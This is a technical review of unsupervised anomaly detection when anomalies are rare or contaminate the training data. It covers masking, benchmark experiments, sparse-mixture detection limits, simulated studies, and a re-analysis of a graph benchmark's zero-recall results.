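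Some detectors memorise their training data by design. PatchCore, an image detector, stores features of its training images and scores a new image by its distance from the nearest stored ones. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, added anomalous test images to the training data until they made up 10% of it, and also kept them in the test set. On VisA, a collection of photographs of manufactured items, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.27, far below chance, while that of another method, reverse distillation, was 0.86. PatchCore tended to score the added anomalies as more normal than new normal images because only the anomalies had exact matches among the stored features. One stored copy is enough for a match, so this failure can occur even when anomalies are rare. The test is harsh, because real defects seldom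 recur pixel for pixel, but a fault that a machine produces repeatedly could have a similar effect.

### Experiments with contaminated training data

The best-known test of masking is in ADBench. Han and colleagues split each data set into training and test parts, then duplicated the anomalies in both, up to six times. In a data set with 5% anomalies, the ADBench median, six copies of each anomaly raise the share to 24%. The median change in AUROC was −16.43% for unsupervised detectors, −0.05% for those using some labels and +0.13% for fully supervised ones. Han and colleagues attribute the unsupervised drop to these methods' assumption that anomalies are a small minority.

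Duplicating every test anomaly the same number of times doesn't change AUROC, so the fall must come from the training data. The labelled methods' steady results also suggest that the features still separated anomalies from normal items. But exact copies are an extreme form of clustering. If k = 5 and an anomaly's closest match in the training data has six copies, its five nearest neighbours are all at the same point. Raising the anomaly ratio by the same amount with scattered anomalies would probably lower AUROC less. In separate tests with artificial anomalies, LOF did best on those that differed slightly from their surroundings, but poorly on clustered ones.

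*FlexUOD* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio of anomalies without making copies, by treating one class of images as normal and mixing in images of other classes until they made up 1%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the data. The paper's simplest detector scores each image by its distance from the average of all the images. If the anomalies form a cluster 10 units from the centre of the normal images, a ratio of 1% shifts that average by only 0.1 units. At 40%, the average is 4 units from the centre of the normal images and 6 from the anomalies, and at 50% it is equally far from both.

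This simple detector had an average AUROC across the six ratios of 0.950 on the image collection STL-10 and 0.870 on CIFAR-10. A different distance measure raised these figures to 0.963 and 0.919. The full method also estimates the ratio and changes its scoring rule when the ratio is high, raising them to 0.980 and 0.942. Four of the six ratios are 20% or more, so the averages mostly describe data far more contaminated than a bank's payments. Liu and colleagues consider ordinary methods of modelling normal data to be effective at low ratios.

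*Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its method adds noise to the training items and trains a network to estimate the correction that would move each one back towards regions where data are dense. An item that needs a large correction gets a high anomaly score. Training pushes the correction towards zero at every training item, including anomalies, so the network learns to score those anomalies as normal. Across ADBench's 57 data sets, mean average precision was 0.627 with clean training data and 0.188 with contaminated training data.

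Part of that gap comes from the test data. The clean runs used half of the normal items for training, which left only the other half for the test set. This raised the proportion of anomalies in the test set and therefore average precision. A fairer comparison is between two versions of the detector that were both fitted on contaminated data. One version skips the 20% of items in each training batch that a slowly updated copy of the network scores as most anomalous. Skipping these items raised average precision from 0.188 to 0.343 and AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70, which is good evidence that the anomalies had distorted the fit.

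The filter is less suited to very rare anomalies. When 0.1% of items are anomalies, at least 199 of every 200 items it skips are normal. Livernoche and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods and Isolation Forest still perform better when contamination is very low.

Experiments on other kinds of data had similar results. *IMPACT* (2026) reports that existing time-series detectors performed steadily worse as training contamination rose from 2% to 10%, and *Serial-OE* (2025) found that more contamination worsened every detector of faulty machine sounds it tested.

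Contamination can even make a detector score anomalies as more normal than normal items. On tables with 10% contamination, Patra and Ben Taieb measured an AUROC for LOF of 0.22 on the cover data set and 0.15 on pendigits. ECOD, which checks how extreme an item is on each feature separately, scored 0.85 and 0.91. Patra and Ben Taieb made the contaminating items by adding strong noise to test anomalies. This would give the real anomalies sparse neighbours, and LOF would rate them as densely packed by comparison. LOF also did no better than chance when fitted on the test data alone, so contamination may not explain the whole failure.

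Another kind of experiment gives the detector the wrong contamination ratio. *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for Isolation Forest, LOF and a one-class support vector machine on six data sets. Accuracy mostly held up and sometimes improved, but the exceptions included a credit-card fraud data set on which all three detectors did worse.

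This is weak evidence about absorption. In common software for Isolation Forest and LOF, the stated ratio changes only the threshold, not the scores. The test sets were also balanced, so a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal items would lower accuracy by only about 2.5 points. If anomalies made up 0.1% of the test set, those false alarms would outnumber them fifty to one.

Little of this evidence concerns contamination between 0% and 1%. Patra and Ben Taieb put the usual range in the literature at 0% to 20%. Some ADBench data sets have natural anomaly ratios below 1%, but averages and medians over the whole collection do not show how detectors did on them. For most detectors, it is reasonable to expect results at 0.1% contamination to fall between the results on clean data and at 1%, but this is an inference.

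### Failures that remain with clean training data

Some anomalies lie where normal items are common. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dog among cats. In raw pixels, a dog with cat-like fur can be closer to some cats than different breeds of cat are to each other. Even a perfect model of the normal pixel values would give that dog a low anomaly score. Removing dogs from the training data or making them rarer would not help. Simulations can isolate this case by placing anomalies either in the bulk of the normal data or in its tails.

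Better features can help because they change which items count as close together. On a collection of photographs of places, FlexUOD's AUROC was 0.877 with features from the image network ResNet-50 and 0.979 with features from CLIP, using the same scoring method and range of anomaly ratios.

Reconstruction methods can also fail on anomalies that are far from all the normal items. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove this for principal component analysis (*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*). The method perfectly reconstructs any item that lies along the directions it keeps, no matter how far out. If it keeps the line along which height and weight rise together, a record with an impossible height and a matching impossible weight can lie on that line and have a reconstruction error of zero. The proof also covers linear autoencoders, once training has found the best solution.

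Ordinary autoencoders can behave similarly. Many use units that output zero below some input level and increase linearly above it. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, so the network acts like a linear one there and can reconstruct distant items with little error. Units whose output levels off reduce this problem, but Bouman and Heskes found that these units can leave a band of low error between two clusters of normal items.

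They also tested an autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It compressed each image into just two numbers, so it could not simply copy its input. After training it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they searched for an image that it rebuilt well but that did not resemble those digits. They found one with a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image. With 0 and 1 as the normal digits, they found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-rebuilt training image.

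The training data contained no anomalies, so contamination can't be the cause. But because Bouman and Heskes were looking for failures, their examples do not show how often real anomalies fall into such regions. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the starting weights, the choice of digits and even the epoch. A user without labelled anomalies therefore cannot tell whether a particular trained network has it.

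### Averaging in graphs, and the claim that rare anomalies are absorbed

In graph detectors, rarity itself can make anomalies look more normal. Many of these detectors use layers that mix each node's attributes with those of its neighbours. Suppose a fraudulent account has nine neighbours, and its attributes differ from the normal value by D. If five of the neighbours are fraudsters with the same attributes and the rest are normal, a plain average over the account and its neighbours differs from normal by 0.6D. If all nine are normal, the average differs by only 0.1D. As fraudsters become rarer, each tends to have fewer fraudulent neighbours, so its averaged attributes move closer to normal.

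Whether this hides the account depends on what the detector scores. If it scores how unusual the averages are, the lone fraudster is harder to detect. A reconstruction detector instead scores the difference between the rebuilt attributes and the original ones. If the rebuilt attributes are close to the average, the error is 0.9D for the lone fraudster and 0.4D for the one with five accomplices, so rarity makes detection easier. Real networks learn more complicated mixtures, but whether rarity helps or hurts detection still depends on the score.

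Zhou and colleagues attribute their graph detectors' zero recall to absorption. If they mean that the anomalies distort the fit, this is hard to reconcile with the mechanisms above, most of which weaken as anomalies become rarer. The idealised density model is a partial exception, since its recall stays just as low but does not fall further. If they mean that the model represents rare anomalies much as it represents normal items, they could well be right, and averaging over neighbours could make the representations more similar as anomalies become rarer.

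Refitting the detector without the anomalies in its training data can help show why it scores them as normal. If their scores then rise relative to those of normal items, the anomalies had distorted the fit, and cleaning the data or using a more robust method should help. If their scores stay low, the detector needs different features or a different way of scoring.

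## Experiments on simulated data

Experimenters who simulate data know which items are anomalies, however rare, because they generate every item. They can also control how much anomalies overlap with normal items, and can sometimes calculate how well the best possible detector would do. Three research groups have recently used simulations to study rare anomalies. All three fitted the standard unsupervised detectors on data without anomalies, so any failure must have a cause other than anomalies distorting the fit.

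The experiments cover two tasks, showing that a data set contains anomalies and identifying them. A method can do well at either task and badly at the other.

### How much data it takes to show that anomalies exist

*Rare anomalies require large datasets* (Klüttermann and Müller, 2025) studies the first task, deciding whether a dataset contains any anomalies. After a flight, for example, an airline may care more about whether an electronic fault occurred than when. Flagging the top 5% of scores cannot answer this, because it flags something even if no fault occurred.

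They generated 100 artificial problems with ten features each. In each problem, a random decision tree with five levels of splits divided the space into 32 boxes, some holding normal items and the rest anomalies. They fitted a detector on N normal items and used it to score N new ones, a share ν of which came from the anomalous boxes. (They call ν the contamination rate, but since the training data were clean, it is the test anomaly ratio.) They then compared the two sets of scores with a statistical test and counted the anomalies as detected if the difference was significant at the 5% level.

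The experiments covered five detectors and four statistical tests, with up to a million items and anomaly ratios spanning five orders of magnitude, for a total of more than three million tests. The success rates of the four tests never differed by more than 22 percentage points, so the results were averaged over them. As anomalies became rarer, success went from almost certain to very unlikely over roughly a tenfold range of ratios. One detector, a Gaussian mixture model, describes the normal data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds. With a million test items, its success rate was 50% at a ratio of about 0.41%, which means that half the time the tests found no significant sign of some 4,100 anomalies.

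For all five detectors, the amount of data needed for a 50% success rate roughly followed one rule:

N ≥ α/ν²

The constant α was about 2 for HBOS, which draws a histogram of each feature and gives high scores to items in the low bars, and about 30 for principal component analysis. Even with α = 1, which none of the five detectors achieved, showing that anomalies exist takes 10,000 items when their ratio is 1% and a million when it is 0.1%. With α = 30, a ratio of 0.1% requires 30 million items. The number of anomalies needed also rises as they become rarer. With α = 1, it rises from 100 at a ratio of 1% to 1,000 at 0.1%.

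Most benchmarks are too small by this standard. Klüttermann and Müller counted 47 classical data sets in the ADBench collection, and only 14 of them have more than 10,000 items. Most of the 47 have ratios far above 1%, which makes the task easier, but even at those ratios only 55% have enough items for a detector with α = 10. The others can still be used to compare detectors, since their labels already show that anomalies exist.

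The square in the rule comes from averaging. Suppose anomalies score d standard deviations higher than normal items on average. They then raise the average score of the whole test set by νd, while chance alone moves that average by about 1/√N. If the clean reference set is much larger than the test set, the rise has an even chance of being significant when νd = 1.96/√N, which gives

N ≈ 4/(d²ν²)

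So α is about 4/d². For the two bell curves used earlier, which are 2 standard deviations apart, α is about 1. An α of 2 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations, and an α of 30 to a gap of about 0.36. If the scores followed bell curves, the AUROCs would be about 0.84 and 0.60, so these detectors probably didn't rank the simulated anomalies very well.

In small data sets, the tests often reported a difference even when there were no anomalies. Klüttermann and Müller attribute this to natural variation between samples, but a valid test at the 5% level should give a false alarm only 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. A likelier cause is that the detector rated its own training items as slightly more normal than they were. To limit the problem, Klüttermann and Müller estimated α with detectors fitted on a million items each.

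They describe the rule as a limit on how rare anomalies can be before it becomes infeasible to prove that they exist. The limit applies to their detectors and tests, not to what is possible in principle. Normal and anomalous boxes in their data never overlap, so a detector given the tree would identify a single anomaly with certainty. At a ratio of 0.1%, a thousand items contain one anomaly, but the rule requires a million items because the detectors learn the boxes poorly and the tests pool all the scores.

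### The detection boundary for rare anomalies

Statisticians call this problem the detection of sparse mixtures. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), David Donoho and Jiashun Jin considered N scores drawn from a normal distribution, except for a small fraction ν that may come from the same distribution shifted upwards. They worked out how large the shift must be before any test can detect that shifted scores are present.

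The answer changes around ν = 1/√N, which for a million items is 0.1%, or 1,000 anomalies. When anomalies are more common than that, even a small shift in their scores adds up over the whole data set. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013) proved in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* that the t-test, which compares averages, is then asymptotically optimal for bell-shaped scores. With enough data, no other test can detect much weaker anomalies, so the square rule is close to a real law in this range.

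Arias-Castro and Wang found the t-test and several other classical tests "grossly suboptimal" when anomalies are rarer than 1/√N. Klüttermann and Müller used the t-test and two tests closely related to the other tests Arias-Castro and Wang found suboptimal. Their fourth test, Anderson–Darling, gives more weight to the tails, but its usual form still averages over the whole distribution.

What matters below 1/√N is how far the anomalies stand out. Write the ratio as ν = N^(−β) and the gap between the two curves as √(2r ln N) standard deviations. For large N, detection is possible if r is greater than

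- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

If r is smaller, every test fails. In a million items, 100 anomalies correspond to β = 2/3, which puts the boundary at a gap of 2.1 standard deviations. Ten anomalies correspond to β = 5/6 and a gap of 3.1. Comparing averages would require gaps of about 20 and 200 standard deviations.

Donoho and Jin also showed that a single test, higher criticism, reaches this boundary without knowing either the ratio or the gap. The name and the basic idea come from the statistician John Tukey. For each threshold, let p be the share of normal items expected to score above it, and compute

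(observed share above the threshold − p) / √(p(1 − p)/N)

The test statistic is the largest of these values. Dividing by the square root makes the values comparable across thresholds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the four that Klüttermann and Müller used, takes the largest difference without dividing. Chance differences are largest near the middle of the distribution, so they hide a small excess in the tail.

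Suppose a million items include 100 anomalies with a gap of 3. The anomalies raise the average by 0.0003, less than a third of its chance variation. By the square rule, a test based on the average would need about 43 million items to detect these anomalies. But about seven of the anomalies score above 4.5, where only three or four normal items are expected. Ten or more items above 4.5 would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, although trying many thresholds weakens this evidence somewhat.

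This shows that anomalies exist but does little to identify them. Some of the ten items above 4.5 are normal, and the other 93 anomalies score lower, among far more normal items. Identification has its own boundary, at r = β. For 100 anomalies in a million, this is a gap of about 4.3, twice the gap at which their existence becomes detectable. At that gap, half of the anomalies score above 4.3, along with only about nine normal items, so most items above 4.3 are anomalies. Between the two boundaries, a bank could tell that some payments were fraudulent but could not identify many of them. *Testing for sparse normal means*, a set of lecture slides, also covers the question of what proportion of the items are anomalies.

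The calculations assume that anomalies' scores are as spread out as normal ones. According to *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), a different spread can change the boundary considerably. The user must also know the distribution of normal scores, which is a bigger practical obstacle. Three or four normal items in a million score above 4.5, and measuring that rate directly would take several million clean items.

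Arias-Castro and Wang avoid this requirement when normal values are symmetric around zero. They give the example of a trial in which each patient takes two blood-pressure drugs in turn. If the drugs work equally well, the largest differences are as likely to favour the new drug as the other. The five largest would all favour the new drug in only one in 32 trials, so that result would suggest the new drug helps at least a few patients. But anomaly scores are rarely symmetric, so detectors cannot use this method directly.

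### Whether the square rule is a law

Klüttermann and Müller support their rule with a thought experiment that uses the same two bell curves, 2 standard deviations apart, but no detectors or statistical tests. The anomalies count as identifiable if the highest of them is higher than every normal item. They searched for the number of normal items at which this happened in half of 3,000 random draws, and found that this number grew roughly with the square of the number of anomalies.

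One can also approximate the figures by calculating when the highest anomaly score and the highest normal score have the same median. The last column extrapolates from the first row using a square law.

| Anomalies | Normal items at which the top anomaly wins half the time | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 170,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 million | 30 million |
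| 10,000 | 220 million | 3 billion |

The square law fits almost perfectly from one anomaly to ten, then increasingly overestimates the number of normal items. Over that range, the number of normal items grows as a power of the number of anomalies, and that power is about 1.4 for a gap of 1, 2.0 for a gap of 2 and 2.6 for a gap of 3. For any fixed gap, the power falls slowly towards 1 as the number of anomalies increases. The square law is therefore a fit over a limited range, and its agreement with the rule for statistical tests is largely a coincidence.

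The thought experiment also concerns identification, because its test is whether the top-ranked item is an anomaly. Klüttermann and Müller mention another method that works only under a similar condition, but they developed it themselves. The theory for anomalies more common than 1/√N gives their rule better support.

### Anomalies inside the normal range

Sparse-mixture theory is simplest when each item has a single score. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to remain optimal in more than one dimension. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by reducing each item to one number. But if that number measures distance from the bulk of the normal data, an anomaly inside the bulk will get an ordinary score.

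*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on anomalies in both positions. In the simplest simulation, each item is one number. About 2,000 normal items follow an exponential distribution, in which values are most common near zero and become steadily rarer as they increase. The anomalies form a narrow group around 1.6, 6.4 or 9. One normal item in five is above 1.6, about one in 600 is above 6.4, and about one in 8,000 is above 9.

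Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of normal items. Isolation Forest, ECOD, nearest-neighbour distance and a self-organizing map (which scores items by their distance from a set of learned typical points) flagged every anomaly around 6.4 and 9 but none around 1.6.

A second simulation had two features, with normal items in four round clouds at the corners of a square. When Grosso and colleagues hid a cluster of anomalies inside one of the clouds, the same four detectors flagged between 0% and 6% of them, while random scoring would have flagged 5%. When they put the cluster in the empty centre of the square, three detectors flagged all of it. ECOD flagged none, because it checks each feature separately and the centre has a middling value on both.

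Rarity cannot explain these misses, because the four detectors learned only from clean data and the anomalies they missed were the more common ones. In the first simulation, 90 anomalies lay around 1.6 (4.5% of the number of normal items) and only five lay around 9 (0.25%). Flagging all five still produced about 100 false alarms.

Grosso and colleagues' own method, SPARKER, looks for places where the tested data are denser or sparser than a clean reference sample. It places a few bell-shaped bumps, or kernels, in feature space and adjusts their positions and heights to approximate the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. The kernels start out wide, so that they respond to distant data, and narrow during training. They also repel one another, which keeps them from all settling in the same place. To decide whether anomalies are present, SPARKER compares its overall result with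 those of 300 runs on anomaly-free data.

The table compares SPARKER with Isolation Forest on both tasks in the first simulation. The "flagged" columns give the share of anomalies identified individually at a false-positive rate of 5%. The "shown to exist" columns give the share of simulated data sets in which the method detected that anomalies were present, using a test that gives a false alarm on 5% of clean data sets. For Isolation Forest, this test uses the average anomaly score over the whole data set.

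| Anomalies | Isolation Forest: flagged | Isolation Forest: shown to exist | SPARKER: flagged | SPARKER: shown to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 around 1.6 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 92% |
| 10 around 6.4 | 100% | 26% | 94% | 80% |
| 5 around 9 | 100% | 18% | 93% | 86% |

Isolation Forest flagged all five of the most extreme anomalies, but its average score could be used to detect their presence in only 18% of data sets. SPARKER nearly always detected the presence of the 90 anomalies around 1.6, but flagged only about a fifth of them. Anomalies and normal items there have the same values, so they are hard to tell apart, and the anomalies are detectable only because there are more items than expected.

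The square-root rule helps to explain these results. The square root of 2,000 is about 45, so 90 anomalies are twice the chance variation for the whole data set and five are about a ninth of it. One test that compares the whole distributions, a version of maximum mean discrepancy, detected the 90 anomalies in every data set but the five in only 7% of data sets. SPARKER works locally, so its sensitivity depends on how many normal items lie near the anomalies. Most of the 90 anomalies lie in a narrow interval around 1.6, along with about 260 normal items, a count that varies by chance by about 16. An interval of the same width around 9 contains 0.16 normal items on average, so five extra items stand out.

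A local excess only exists if anomalies are close together. SPARKER therefore benefits from the clustering that causes masking in nearest-neighbour detectors, and it would probably miss anomalies scattered thinly through the bulk of the data. In one test, Grosso and colleagues used samples of 1,000 lines that included imitations of Dante's *Divine Comedy* written by a language model. When 5% of the lines were imitations, SPARKER detected their presence almost every time, at least five times as often as the methods they compared it with. Its highest-scoring lines included two groups that each shared an opening, and one of these openings, "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), never occurs in the poem.

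SPARKER's advantage is less consistent than these examples suggest. In simulated particle collisions with five measurements each, the number of clustered anomalies was, at its lowest, 0.125% of the number of normal events. SPARKER detected their presence in 70% of data sets with two kernels, but in only 32% with its default of five. The figure for a simple density score was 41%. Combining the two versions of SPARKER gave 66%, which is more useful when the best number of kernels isn't known in advance. When the anomalies were spread smoothly over the data, the density score detected their presence in 92% of data sets, compared with 71% for the best version of SPARKER.

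### Ideal detectors and the number of known faults

Wheat and colleagues simulated a factory with few faulty parts to train detectors on. Healthy parts formed three clusters in a row, and faulty parts formed a shell around the middle cluster, halfway to the other two. They compared 14 detectors, six of them unsupervised, on training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 parts, of which between 0.05% and 20% were faulty.

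Wheat and colleagues removed all faulty parts before fitting the unsupervised detectors, partly to avoid masking, and half of the 40,960 test parts were faulty. The experiment therefore did not test these detectors with only 0.05% anomalies. The training ratio could affect the unsupervised detectors only indirectly, for example through settings such as the number of neighbours, which Wheat and colleagues chose with the help of labels. The results do not show how contamination affects the detectors, and they provide little evidence of how the detectors would perform on a production line where faults are rare.

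The experiments are more informative about detectors that learn from labelled faults. For these, the number of faulty examples mattered more than their share of the training set. In the version with ten features, unsupervised detectors did best on average with up to 30 faulty examples. With 40 or more, detectors that combine labels with unsupervised methods did best, whether the training set had 1,000 parts or 10,000. Forty faulty parts are 4% of the smaller set but 0.4% of the larger. With two features, fully supervised detectors did best from 25 faulty examples in the smallest training set and from 50 in the largest. Adding healthy parts rarely made a significant difference.

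Having few faulty examples also made it hard to choose a detector. With 1,000 training parts and a ratio of 0.5%, only five parts were faulty, and each round of validation tested the detectors on one of them. In the two-feature version, the detector that looked best in validation could have an AUROC almost 48 points lower on the test data. Thresholds were also unreliable with 1,000 training parts. Wheat and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, but the nearest-neighbour detector's actual rate ranged from about 1% to 100%. With 10,000 parts, it stayed between 0.8% and 1.7%.

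Since Wheat and colleagues knew the exact distributions, they could also build an ideal detector for each version of the problem. It scores a part by

ln(density of faulty parts at that point / density of healthy parts at that point)

No score can find more faults than the ideal detector's at the same false-positive rate. The overlap between healthy and faulty parts was adjusted so that the ideal detectors for two and ten features both had an AUROC of 99%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the ideal detector missed 7.4% of faults with two features and 15% with ten. Two problems can therefore have the same AUROC while one has about twice as many unavoidable misses.

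These figures also help in judging real detectors. With 10,000 training parts, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 8% to 9.3% of faults in the two-feature version, which is close to the best possible. With ten features, it missed about 22% to 26% of faults, and more than half of those misses were unavoidable.

If only 0.1% of parts were faulty, even the ideal detectors, at a false-positive rate of 1%, would raise 11 or 12 false alarms for every fault they found. More training data or better modelling could not improve on that. The factory would have to accept more missed faults or measure something else about its parts.

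## Experiments that remove anomalies from real data

Simulated anomalies are only as realistic as the formula that generates them. The alternative is to start with real, labelled data and remove most of the anomalies. The experimenter must then decide which anomalies to keep and what to do with the others, and those decisions can affect the results as much as the lower proportion of anomalies does.

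### Tables with six anomalies or six hundred

Emmott and colleagues have done this on the largest scale. In 2013 they built test sets from 19 public data sets, varying the anomaly ratio, how clustered the anomalies were, and how hard they were to tell from normal items. Their later meta-analysis uses the same 19 sources and adds a fourth property, the number of irrelevant features. They split each source into a normal part and an anomalous part, then drew items from both until anomalies made up 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the test set, leaving out the remaining anomalies. To measure difficulty, they trained a classifier on the true labels and took the probability it gave to the wrong class. In total they built 25,685 test sets and ran eight unsupervised detectors on each.

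They dropped a test set if none of the eight detectors beat random scores at the 0.1% significance level. When detectors were judged by AUROC, 73% of the test sets with a ratio of 0.1% failed this check, compared with 25% of those with a ratio of 10%. They then fitted a regression to the results on the remaining test sets. The table converts its coefficients into effects on a detector that starts with an AUROC of 0.75.

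| Change in the test set | AUROC | Average precision divided by its chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly ratio rises from 0.1% to 10% | 0.75 to 0.54 | falls by 81% |
| Average difficulty rises from 10% to 40% | 0.75 to 0.63 | falls by 30% |
| Anomalies' variance halves, so they are more clustered | 0.75 to 0.73 | falls by 14% |

The filter would make detectors appear to rank anomalies much better when they are rare, as in the first row, even if the ratio had no effect. A test set contained at most 6,000 items, so at a ratio of 0.1% it had at most six anomalies. To pass the significance test, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.84 with six anomalies but only 0.54 with 600. The filter therefore kept only excellent results at 0.1% but let mediocre ones through at 10%. Emmott and colleagues say that results vary more when there are few anomalies, with more striking successes and more complete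 failures.

The fall in the last column is also partly arithmetic, because a perfect detector can reach only ten times the chance level at a ratio of 10%. Average precision itself rises with the ratio, by a factor of about eight in a set of 6,000 items.

The effect of clustering is easier to believe, since the filter is less likely to be biased towards one pattern. Judged by average precision, 59% of the test sets with clustered anomalies failed the check, compared with 41% of those with scattered anomalies. But the two groups differ in more than their pattern, because the procedure made anomalies scattered by favouring points that increased their variance. Such points tend to lie far from everything else, where most detectors find them easily.

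The detectors' settings also affected how much masking could occur. Emmott and colleagues set LOF's k to 3% of the data, or 180 neighbours in a set of 6,000. At that setting, 6 or even 60 anomalies cannot mask one another, but 300 can. They gave Isolation Forest subsamples of 2,048 items instead of the usual 256, which removes much of the protection against masking that small subsamples offer. Isolation Forest was the best detector overall, with a typical AUROC of 0.75. On the most clustered anomalies it dropped to 0.68, level with LOF and behind angle-based outlier detection, which reached 0.74. That method scores an item by how much the directions from it to its neighbours vary. They vary less for an item at the edge of the data, because the others all lie on one side of it.

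The choice of source data mattered more for AUROC than any of these factors. Leaving the source out of the regression reduced the explained variation in AUROC by 24 percentage points, compared with 7 for the anomaly ratio and 5 for the choice of detector.

### Nine detectors on three altered graphs

The graph benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, published in May 2026, is the most direct test of very low anomaly ratios on real data. They reduced the ratio in three graphs to 0.5% and then to 0.1%. Before the reduction, 6.66% of users in the Twitter graph from the first section were labelled as spreaders of misinformation. PubMed had 19,717 biomedical papers linked by citations, and 3.04% of the papers were anomalies in their links or their subject matter. Credit had 30,000 card users linked by similar behaviour, 22.12% of whom defaulted. At 0.1%, 47 anomalies remain in Twitter, 19 in PubMed and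 30 in Credit.

They chose which anomalies to keep in three ways. As the names suggest, core-cluster retention keeps anomalies from the middle of a group of anomalies, edge-cluster retention keeps those at its edge, and random retention picks them at random.

Three of the nine detectors, GCNAE, DOMINANT and CoLA, have appeared already. MLPAE is an autoencoder that uses only each node's attributes and ignores the links. AnomalyDAE uses two linked autoencoders, one for attributes and one for structure. GAD-NR tries to rebuild each node's neighbourhood. SmoothGNN scores a node by how strongly it resists being averaged with its neighbours, and HUGE-GAD looks for nodes that differ from those they link to. AHFAN combines graph filters with attention, which weights some neighbours more than others.

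The puzzling result in the first section came from using core-cluster retention on the Twitter data. When the anomaly ratio fell from 6.66% to 0.1%, GCNAE's AUROC rose from 91.2% to 93.7%, but its recall fell from 28.5% to zero and its average precision fell from 28.3% to 0.66%.

Most other detectors also found no anomalies. Excluding the misprinted Credit core results, the tables contain 69 runs at a ratio of 0.1%, and 59 of them have zero recall. In ten of those 59, an unsupervised detector had an AUROC above 0.9.

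Zhou and colleagues attribute the zero recalls to absorption. The alternative explanation is that the detectors rank anomalies as well as before, but too few anomalies remain for any to reach the top of a list crowded with unusual normal nodes.

### What the ratio alone predicts

The odds formula can distinguish between these explanations because it gives the average precision to expect if the ranking stays the same. On the original Twitter graph, GCNAE's average precision of 28.3% corresponds to about 0.395 true alarms for every false one. Lowering the anomaly ratio from 6.66% to 0.1% divides those odds by 71, which gives an average precision of 0.55%, compared with the reported 0.66%. The calculation is rough because average precision is a mean of many precisions, but it is close enough to show whether something else went wrong.

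Random retention is the fairest setting for applying it, because the anomalies kept should resemble those removed. The table shows the results in this setting for the seven unsupervised detectors that ran on Twitter. It omits AnomalyDAE, which ran out of memory, and AHFAN, which appears to learn from labels.

| Detector | AUROC at 6.66% | AUROC at 0.1% | Average precision at 6.66% | Expected at 0.1% | Reported at 0.1% |
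|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCNAE | 0.91 | 0.92 | 28.3% | 0.55% | 0.68% |
| SmoothGNN | 0.80 | 0.71 | 21.1% | 0.37% | 0.25% |
| MLPAE | 0.85 | 0.89 | 19.6% | 0.34% | 0.44% |
| DOMINANT | 0.70 | 0.75 | 10.5% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| HUGE-GAD | 0.63 | 0.61 | 9.9% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| GAD-NR | 0.57 | 0.61 | 7.9% | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| CoLA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 6.2% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The ratio alone predicts nearly the whole collapse, and the same holds on the other two graphs. In all 23 such comparisons across the three graphs, the reported average precision is between 0.67 and 2.6 times the expected one, and in 15 it is higher than expected. If the detectors had absorbed the anomalies, it should have been consistently lower.

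The same arithmetic explains zero recall if the detectors flag as many nodes as there are anomalies. Zhou and colleagues do not state their rule for flagging nodes, but this one would fit most of the unsupervised results. Suppose GCNAE's precision near the top of the original Twitter list was about 30%. At an anomaly ratio of 0.1%, it would fall to 0.6%, so a list of 47 users would contain about 0.3 anomalies on average. Zero is then the most likely result, and it is little evidence of whether the detector has changed.

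The problem is even clearer on PubMed, where GCNAE had an AUROC of 0.99 with edge-cluster retention at 0.1% but found none of the 19 anomalies. In a graph of this size, that AUROC means that about 260 normal papers outrank the average anomaly. At 0.5% retention, where the list could be five times as long, GCNAE found 45 of the 98 anomalies.

### Do rare anomalies look more normal?

If absorption occurs, AUROC should also fall as anomalies become rarer. With random retention at 0.1%, AUROC rose in 17 of the 23 comparisons and fell in six, but at 0.5% it rose in only ten and fell in 13. The rises at 0.1% could mean that detectors improve once most of the contamination is gone, as the mechanisms in the earlier sections would suggest. However, the detectors probably all scored the same few remaining anomalies, so an easy draw of 19 or 30 anomalies would raise most of their results together. These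 results are therefore not good evidence that rarity helps or that it generally hurts.

SmoothGNN on Twitter is the best candidate for a real decline. Its AUROC dropped from 0.80 to 0.71 at an anomaly ratio of 0.1%, and to 0.70 at 0.5%. At 0.5%, 238 anomalies remained, so the random choice of which to keep should change the AUROC by only about two points. Average precision at that ratio was 1.1%, below the 1.9% expected from the ratio alone.

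This could happen in at least two ways. First, SmoothGNN relies on comparing each node with its neighbours, and averaging over neighbours is the only mechanism described earlier by which rarity itself can make an anomaly look more normal. Second, the result could come from how Zhou and colleagues lowered the ratio.

The surplus anomalies, about 3,100 users on Twitter, stay in the graph as supposedly normal nodes with averaged attributes but their original links. If SmoothGNN still gives them high scores, the real anomalies rank lower.

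In a separate test on the full Twitter graph, Zhou and colleagues removed half of the attribute data and filled the gaps with averages. HUGE-GAD's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.91. Removing information should not make misinformation so much easier to find, so filling in averages can evidently change what a detector responds to.

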